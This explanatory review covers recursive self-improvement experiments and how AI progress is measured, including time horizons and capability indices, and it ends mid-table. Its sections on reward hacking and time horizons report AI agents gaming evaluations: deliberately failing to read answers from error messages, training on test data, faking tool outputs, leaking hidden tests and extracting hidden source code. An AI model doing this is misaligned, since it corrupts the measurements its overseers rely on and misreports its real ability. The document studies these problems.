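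Their system, DGM-H, extends DGM by putting the agent that does the task and the improver into one program. The improver can rewrite the whole program, including itself, but the rules for choosing parents and scoring versions stay fixed. They ran DGM-H for 100 rounds on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions (the scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs.

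| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| DGM, with instructions that people adapted to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |

DGM-H clearly beat the version with a fixed improver, but its lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, where DGM needs no adaptation, DGM-H gained 18.3 points on the full benchmark, about the same as DGM's 16.5. The editable improver seems to have replaced human customisation without performing much better.

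Zhang and colleagues then compared old and new improvers on a third task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They took agents from the earlier DGM-H runs, froze the improver, and gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders. A grader's score is the share of its grades that match human experts' grades.

| Improver | Starting grader | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
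| Original | From earlier runs | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| From earlier runs | Original | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The first and third rows start from the same grader and use the same number of rounds, though they may not have cost the same. The new improver did much better, on a task it had never seen. This is the best evidence so far that a system of this kind can get better at improving agents.

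The improvers had started keeping a record of scores across versions and a notebook of conclusions and plans. In one paper-review run, the improver noted that version 55 had the best accuracy but accepted only 25% of papers, while version 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining the two. When a later edit overcorrected and the agent accepted 94% of papers, the improver identified the cause in its notes and tightened the criteria again in the next edit.

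The size of the gap is misleading, however. The original grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so fixing the format was enough to raise its score to whatever the underlying model could already achieve. The new improver reliably fixed the format and the old one usually didn't, but that doesn't show how much better the new one would be at refining a grader that already worked.

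The advantage also mostly disappeared in a longer experiment. With 200 rounds and improvers that could rewrite themselves, runs that began with the transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a frozen improver, so the extra rounds and self-rewriting added only 0.010.

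Scores above 0.640 were possible. A grader that other researchers had built by hand scored 0.670, and DGM-H raised it to 0.700 when it started from there. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement, partly because the tasks and the evaluation were fixed. The University of Cambridge gives a similar reason for stalls in its account of the Red Queen Gödel Machine: once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, the test can't guide further improvement.

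### AIDE² and the ignition test

AIDE² comes from Weco AI, a company that develops research agents. Throughout its eight-day run, the improver was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. The loop's final version, version 85, matched or beat that agent on all four held-out benchmarks. This result measures how well version 85 does research tasks. To find out whether it had also become a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues had to use it as the improver.

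Srikanth and colleagues did this with version 47, the best agent after 50 rounds. In three runs, version 47 improved a copy of itself for 50 rounds, and in three others, the production agent improved the same starting copy. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Version 47 reached roughly its final level after 20 rounds on average, compared with 40 for the production agent. If that difference is real, version 47 is a faster improver but doesn't produce a better final agent. Three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues say that more would be too expensive.

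The test also had no runs with the starting agent as the improver, so it can't show whether version 47 had become better at improving agents than the one the loop started from. Version 47 was tested only against the production agent, which had a grade of 0.749 on the selection tasks, compared with 0.703 for the starting agent. If the starting agent would have made a poor improver, then matching the production agent means version 47 had improved a good deal.

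The rewrites give some reason to expect diminishing returns. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into each prompt. Version 85 chooses among five general strategies, and every five steps it tries a different one on the best solution so far. Its prompts also contain a short summary instead of the whole history. The summary cut the typical prompt to a seventh of its former length on one held-out benchmark and to about a fiftieth on two others, which leaves more of a fixed budget for further attempts. But prompts that short have little left to cut, so later rewrites would have to save budget in other ways.

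The held-out results don't show steady progress in the second half of the run. Version 85 did best on two of the four benchmarks and version 47 on the other two.

### High scores and good descendants

The agent that scores highest on a task may not be the best one to build on. Its score might depend on a trick that later edits can't build on, while a lower-scoring agent might have a design they can extend. Researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM, 2025) around this idea. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between benchmark performance and the potential for self-improvement.

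HGM judges a potential parent by its *clade*, which is the version itself and all its descendants. Liu and colleagues give the rule. If the members of a clade have solved s tasks and failed f in total, HGM draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

The average of this distribution is close to the clade's success rate, and κ controls how far the draws spread around it. The version with the highest draw writes the next edit. The randomness gives clades with few tests a chance of being selected, since their potential is still uncertain.

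For example, suppose version A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 30 of 100, while version B solved 8 of 20 and its descendants solved 60 of 100. A rule based on each version's own score would favour A, at 60% to B's 40%. HGM would usually choose B, because B and its descendants together solved 57% of their tasks, compared with 35% for A and its descendants.

According to a theorem in the HGM paper, knowing the true potential of every clade would be enough, under certain assumptions, to imitate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. But HGM has to estimate that potential from a limited number of tests. Descendants can score well because their ancestor was good at writing edits, or because they inherited a scaffold that was already good. The difference may not matter for choosing a parent, but a clade's success doesn't prove that its ancestor was better at making improvements.

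Zhang and colleagues used a related rule to choose which agents to transfer to mathematics grading. They picked the agent whose descendants had improved most on its performance, and gave less weight to improvements that took more generations.

### Improving the training method

The loops above change scaffolds. For gains to compound through the weights, AI systems would have to find better ways to train models. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) measures this step separately. Agents receive ten research projects, each with working code that trains a model, and try to improve the training algorithm. An agent has four hours to write code and twelve to run it, and a hidden evaluation scores the result. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best achievable result scores 1.0.

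Across 29 configurations of six AI systems, the average score was 0.166, about 7% of the way from the original algorithm to the best achievable result. The best system reached 0.250, or 17% of the way.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not attempt the main problem, which was changing how the model learns. These scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for the 122 that did. As reasoning effort increased, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094, slightly worse than the original algorithms, to 0.196.

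*AI4AI-Bench* concludes that current agents recover a competent standard method but don't design a better one. The benchmark covers only one step, so it can't show whether a model trained with an improved algorithm would find the next improvement sooner.

Some other studies also stop at the first step. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an inner loop tunes the settings of a training run, and an outer loop rewrites the inner loop's search code. Both loops use the same language model, so a stronger model can't explain any gain, but the outer loop uses extra computing power. The paper leaves the next step, having the system improve its own outer loop, to future work. When self-training loops have run for longer, their gains have often faded, and the smallest R-Zero model peaked after a single round.

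### How luck can look like improvement

The bias that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores is easy to calculate. Suppose that 80 versions each have a true success rate of 40%, and that the loop tests each one on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) = 0.063, or 6.3 points

The average version solves 24 tasks. If the errors are independent, about one version in 80 will solve 33 or more, so the best will appear to score about 55%. The apparent gain grows with the number of versions tested:

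| Versions tested | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 40% | 47% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

On a chart, this looks like a self-improving system with diminishing returns.

The errors are usually not fully independent. If all 80 versions attempt the same 60 tasks, an unusually easy set raises every score and gives no version an advantage. If shared causes like this account for half of the variance, the expected best score is about 51% instead of 55%. This smaller bias is still large enough to be mistaken for the gain from one or two successful rounds.

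Luck can also hide real improvement. If a version with a true rate of 40% scores 55% by luck, later versions have to beat 55%. A new version with a true rate of 50% would beat that score about 18% of the time, so the loop would probably reject it and appear to have stalled. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a false acceptance can derail the rest of a search in AIDE², because the improver edits the lucky version next. Retesting the current best version before each comparison would reduce this problem.

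The same bias can affect a comparison between improvers. Each final grade in the ignition test is the highest among up to 50 versions in a run, so both averages probably include some luck. The comparison is roughly fair because both improvers get the same number of rounds, but an improver that writes more varied edits could gain more from selection without producing better agents on average. Testing the final agents on held-out benchmarks would fix this, but Srikanth and colleagues say cost prevented it.

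Zhang and colleagues avoided most of the bias in the mathematics experiment by choosing graders on one set of tasks and reporting their scores on another.

### How exploiting the score can look like improvement

An agent can also raise its score in ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of the field for practitioners, collects several cases from benchmarks in which agents build or train other AI systems. One agent wrote a program that failed on purpose because the error messages revealed the answers. Others trained on the test data or submitted a model that someone else had already tuned. DGM's logs contain faked tool outputs. According to the overview, stronger models engage in reward hacking more often and more subtly.

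Exploitation of the scoring is especially a problem when measuring whether improvements compound. If each new version is better at finding weaknesses in the scoring, scores can rise faster and faster while the useful work stays the same.

AIDE² gives some idea of how common reward hacking is. Srikanth and colleagues asked its agents to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, and showed them how fast each kernel ran on its own. They then put the kernels into complete training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the starting agent engaged in reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases, version 47 in 39%, and version 85 in 32%. The production agent's rate was also 39%.

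Their definition covers any case where the measured gain doesn't carry over to the real goal, so some of these cases may be legitimate optimisation for the wrong conditions. The sample is also small. The fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from 21 cases to 12, which is only about two standard errors even if the cases are independent. Version 85's lead over the production agent is three cases and could easily be chance.

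Hidden tests are a plausible reason for the decline in exploitation. An AIDE² agent sees a public score while it works on a task, but the loop selects agents by a private score on data they never see, so a rewrite that only inflates the public score doesn't help an agent get selected. However, Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites reduced the exploitation, and they didn't run a comparison that selected agents by their public scores.

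Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), an article by a software consultancy about Weco's July announcement, credits the loop with inventing three layers of defence against reward hacking. One of these was a rule that penalises unusually high scores. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. (The article also gives higher rates of reward hacking than the September paper, falling from 63% to 34%, but the direction is the same.)

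Another rewrite repaired a fault in the evaluation. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, and version 85 includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it, but the fix could still have raised the agent's grade without making the agent any better at research. This is another reason the held-out benchmarks are a safer guide to the size of the gain.

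### The claim of "first evidence"

Weco titled its July 2026 announcement "AIDE²: First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement". Two months later, the preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that existing studies "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

The two statements mostly differ over what "recursive" means. Srikanth and colleagues call a loop recursive if each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, and AIDE² clearly meets that definition. Wu and colleagues also require the gains to improve the system's ability to produce further gains. AIDE² hasn't been shown to do this, because the ignition test was inconclusive.

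Noqta reports that Weco places AIDE² on the first level of the company's own scale, which covers sustained improvement that carries over to new tasks under a fixed budget. The second level, "ignition", requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements. Weco also said it didn't believe the current system was close to an intelligence explosion.

The word "first" is harder to defend. Under Weco's broader definition, SICA and DGM had already shown recursive self-improvement in 2025. Under the stricter definition, Hyperagents had stronger evidence in March 2026, because its new improver beat the old one from the same starting point. AIDE² has a better human baseline than many earlier systems and a strict spending limit, but Weco was evaluating its own technology.

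In their survey, Wu and colleagues accept that some systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", which is consistent with the Hyperagents result. Another survey, *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), similarly distinguishes bounded self-refinement, which is already in industrial use, from the open-ended kind. To show reliable acceleration, a system would have to pass the improver test repeatedly, with each new improver beating the last by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. Neither Hyperagents nor AIDE² has shown this for even two successive improvers.

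## What the vertical axis measures: scores, time horizons and capability indices

The same history of improvement can look like a levelling curve, a straight line or an exponential, depending on the quantity on the vertical axis. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which has to level off by 100%. Suppose that a model's log-odds of success, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, rise by 1.8 every year:

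| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.35 | −1.55 | 0.25 | 2.05 | 3.85 |
| Score | 3.4% | 17.5% | 56.2% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| Gain in points | | 14.1 | 38.7 | 32.4 | 9.3 |

The score seems to speed up for two years and then slow down, although the log-odds rise steadily throughout. The bend in the last three scores therefore isn't enough to show whether progress is running out, though a real slowdown would also bend the curve.

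Faulty tasks can put the highest achievable score well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tests rejected every correct repair, an agent that honestly solved all the other tasks would score only 84%.

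OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This raises scores, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test, whereas faulty tests otherwise lower them. A score that levels off at 80% could therefore come from a capable agent held back by faulty tests or from a weaker one that has memorized some of the repairs.

A repair that passes the tests may also not be good enough to accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its research updates, *Notes*, that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

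A benchmark is *saturated* when the best scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, but its scores aren't comparable with those from the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no consistent set of scores for plotting a long-term trend. Time horizons and capability indices are two attempts to solve this problem.

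### How METR builds a time horizon

METR describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts very different tasks on one scale, from picking out a shell script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips (eight hours). Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

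1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, it uses an estimate.
2. An agent attempts every task several times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, success means reaching a threshold that represents human performance.
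3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

With logarithms to base 2, the curve is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. For an invented agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, the curve gives:

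| Task length | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

METR estimates h from the success rates. If an agent solves 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at one hour, which is halfway between half an hour and two hours on a logarithmic scale.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes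 solved the rest.

The result also depends on whom METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintain it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. If the ratio were the same for all tasks, switching to maintainers' times would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. But errors that are larger for some tasks than for others can change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using other people's estimates of how long each repair takes. Those horizons doubled about twice as fast as the ones from METR's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates were too low for the easiest repairs, which would make older, weaker models look worse than they were.

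### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The agent in the example has an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes. The log-odds at 80% are 1.39, so the ratio between the two horizons is

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.39/β)

With a β of 0.6, the 50% horizon is 5 times as long as the 80% horizon. If β were twice as large, the curve would be steeper and the ratio would be only 2.2. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The curves are shallow partly because the time a task takes a human only roughly predicts how hard it is for a model, so models fail even some quite short tasks.

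The two horizons grow at the same rate if β stays the same across models. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times for them.

At 99% reliability, the agent's horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

### Where the tasks run out

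METR can put an upper limit on an agent's time horizon only if the agent fails some tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

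Suppose an estimate used only five tasks of about 20 hours each, with β again at 0.6. Three successes would give a horizon of 32 hours, four would give 99 hours, and five would set no upper limit on it. METR's actual estimates also use shorter tasks, but these provide little information about an agent that solves nearly all of them.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Timothy B. Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can tell from this whether progress had sped up or the estimate was a statistical artefact. METR (2026) called the enlarged collection "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

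The choice of tasks also affects the apparent growth between models that are well within the range. When METR enlarged the collection, the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's horizon went from being 26 times as long as GPT-4's to 61 times as long, though neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. (In March 2026 it also corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.)

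Cheating is an even bigger source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

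| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three values robust. Its usual rule is sensible for measuring honest work, but it may be too strict, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the scoring rule alone makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

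METR has since changed what it measures. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

On 20 November, METR published an updated time-horizon chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

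The models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, although Newsroom America also reports that the newest models reached "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has to rely on human graders for tasks like these, and one of its researchers expects trends to remain hard to establish.

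### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model and doesn't need human times. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, and gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

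expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring the expected scores closest to the published ones.

Not every model has to take every benchmark. If an old model and a newer one share one benchmark, and the newer one shares another with the latest, the middle model connects the two benchmarks. This is how the index can continue when a benchmark saturates. The table shows expected scores on three invented benchmarks:

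| Ability | Easy (D = 130, α = 0.15) | Medium (D = 150, α = 0.10) | Hard (D = 160, α = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 82% | 27% | 2% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 99% | 73% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% | 88% |

Ability rises by ten points in every row. The easy benchmark's score has almost stopped rising by 160, just as the hard one's is rising fastest. An increase from 99% to nearly 100% on the easy benchmark could reflect ten points of ability or one faulty task, so most of the information about strong models has to come from harder benchmarks.

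One index point raises the log-odds by α, which is 0.10 on the medium benchmark and 0.20 on the hard one, so a point does not correspond to a fixed number of percentage points. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 160 is not twice as able as one at 80, though a gain of 20 points is twice a gain of 10 on this scale.

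Whether a trend is straight depends partly on the formula behind the index. If Epoch replaced every ability C with 2^C, did the same for difficulties, and took logarithms before comparing them, the formula would fit the scores equally well, but a trend that was linear in the old index would be exponential in the new one.

Using the index also means assuming that one number can describe a model. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But which model is ahead depends on the mix of benchmarks. Astra reaches 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software benchmarks, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

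### A straight line and an exponential for the same progress

METR's formula has almost the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues note the similarity to item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, which estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

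If both methods measure the same ability, each doubling of the time horizon should add a fixed number of index points, k:

h = h₀ · 2^((C − C₀)/k)

Here h₀ and C₀ are the horizon and the index of some reference model. An index that rises in a straight line then implies a time horizon that grows exponentially. The steady progress in this section's first table can illustrate this. Suppose that all the benchmark's tasks take one hour, β is 0.6, and k is 4:

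| Year | Score on one-hour tasks | Index | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 126 | 75 seconds |
| 1 | 17.5% | 138 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 56.2% | 150 | 80 minutes |
| 3 | 88.6% | 162 | 10.7 hours |
| 4 | 97.9% | 174 | 85 hours |

The score levels off, the index gains 12 points every year, and the horizon grows eightfold every year. All three columns describe the same model family, so one chart can show exponential progress and another linear progress without contradiction.

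Published values for real models allow a rough test of whether k is constant. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives indices of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1. The time horizons come from METR, and the one for o1 is taken from Timothy Lee's report of METR's figure.

| Model | Index | 50% horizon | Index points per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes | |
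| o1 | 142.3 | about 40 minutes | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 214 minutes | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 11.3 hours | 7.2 |

The last column should be constant. It varies, but the horizons are uncertain enough to explain the difference. If o1's true horizon were 55 minutes instead of 40, the first two values would both be about 4. The third value depends on how METR scores cheating, and falls to 2.8 with the 71-hour estimate.

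From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by an average of 4.1 points per doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol should have a horizon of about 27 hours, which is within METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra should have a horizon of about 54 hours. That is not far from its reported horizon of a working week, although the reported horizon comes from a new set of tasks and might not be comparable. The data are therefore consistent with a constant number of points per doubling, but also with one that varies considerably. Astra's mathematics and software indices differ by six points, which would correspond to a nearly threefold difference in horizon.

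The link also can't hold indefinitely. Kwa and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general AI could have an infinite time horizon, because it would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. Its index would still be finite, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before then, even if the index kept rising in a straight line.

Neither measure directly describes ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to forecasters using the ECI to extend METR's chart, because he thinks the resulting horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through these two rates crosses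 50% at roughly two hours, far below the leading models' horizons on METR's tasks.

If real work were harder than METR's tasks by a constant factor, its horizon would be lower but would double just as often. Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period for comparing growth rates, especially when the two horizons come from different kinds of task.

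## Telling linear from exponential growth

Over a few months, linear and exponential growth can look almost identical. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 50% time horizons for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. A straight line through the first and last estimates rises by 0.9 minutes a day, and an exponential through the same points doubles every 158 days. The table compares both curves with METR's estimates, in minutes.

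| Date | Model | METR's estimate (95% interval) | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 121 (74 to 201) | 121 | 121 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 214 (117 to 480) | 222 | 199 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 320 | 320 |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 (about 300 to 4,000) | 385 | 441 |
| 24 November 2026 | | | 647 | 1,583 |

GPT-5 falls between the two curves. By February 2026 the curves are still only 56 minutes apart, and both values would fit well within the interval METR had already estimated for Opus 4.5.

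Opus 4.6's measured horizon was well above both the linear and exponential forecasts. It was closer to the exponential, but its interval includes both. METR had by then corrected its curve fitting, which lowered recent horizons, so the old method would have put Opus 4.6 even higher. The choice of tasks matters more than this correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 431 minutes when it leaves out publicly available tasks, which is 10 minutes below the exponential forecast and 46 above the linear one. The horizon drops mainly because the model did so well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

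A year after Opus 4.5, the exponential reaches 1,583 minutes (about 26 hours), 2.4 times as high as the line. A gap that large should be easy to detect, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on these tasks. Waiting for more data will therefore help only if the test also includes longer tasks.

### A fair comparison

A fair test of linear against exponential growth has five steps:

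1. Choose the scale and the rule for including models before looking at the results.
2. Fit every candidate curve, allowing for the errors in the measurements.
3. Test each curve on data that played no part in fitting it.
4. Penalise curves with extra parameters, because a more flexible curve can follow the noise.
5. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices and report the range of results.

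Whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, since a capability index can rise in a straight line while the time horizon of the same models grows exponentially. Analysts usually include only models that set a record when they were released. This favours models whose scores were high by luck, but it distorts the result less than choosing models after seeing their scores.

METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the time horizon measurements. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

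The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon because much of the error is common to all models. Kwa and colleagues explain that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, which has little effect on the doubling time. Errors in the recorded times of the longest tasks affect it more. Those tasks are probably shorter than recorded, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This would inflate the horizons of the newest models most.

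Linear and exponential fits can be tested on data left out of them. In METR's January table, six models each beat every earlier model: two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 (3.5 and 3.6 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (60 minutes), and the three models above. Fitting a line and an exponential to the first five gives forecasts for Opus 4.5, and fitting them to all six gives forecasts for Opus 4.6.

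| Forecast for | Line | Exponential | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 174 | 303 | 320 (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 248 | 447 | 719 (about 300 to 4,000) |

The exponential curve forecast much better than the line both times. The line's first forecast is barely inside the interval, and its second is outside it. There are only two forecasts, and the table has no models between November 2023 and February 2025. Still, the longer record is enough to tell the two curves apart, while the three models from 2025 were not.

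*Extra parameters.* One common penalty is the Akaike information criterion, corrected for small samples:

AICc = n · ln(SSR/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

Here n is the number of models, SSR is the sum of the squared errors, and K is the number of quantities the fit estimates, including the size of the random scatter. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest value. With 12 models, a straight line (K = 3) has a penalty of 9, and a line whose slope changes at an unknown date (K = 5) has a penalty of 20. The change of slope must therefore reduce SSR by about 60% to be worth including.

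METR's usual method estimates a separate steepness for each model's success curve. METR compared it with about a dozen alternatives by removing one family of similar tasks at a time, refitting the curves, and predicting the results on the removed tasks. The simpler approach of giving every model the same steepness predicted those results best, which suggests that the separate estimates mostly add noise.

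*Other reasonable choices.* METR also calculated how much several choices would change the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| A different curve for success rates | up to 35% lower |
| Only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | about 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

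METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these four choices, often a factor of two in either direction. All four lower the newest models' 50% horizons and generally change older models' less, so each would make recent growth look slower. But many of them raise the 80% horizons, so a study that reported only the standard 50% horizon would miss an important part of the uncertainty.

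### Why R² depends on the axis

Many papers judge a curve by R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for a curve that does worse than always guessing the mean. It can be calculated from errors in minutes or in the logarithm of minutes, and the results differ. In minutes, a miss of ten minutes counts the same whether the true horizon is two minutes or two hours. In logarithms, a prediction of twice the true horizon counts the same whether that horizon is short or long.

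Suppose that four models have horizons of 2, 8, 32 and 128 minutes, and two curves make these predictions:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | R², plain axis | R², logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
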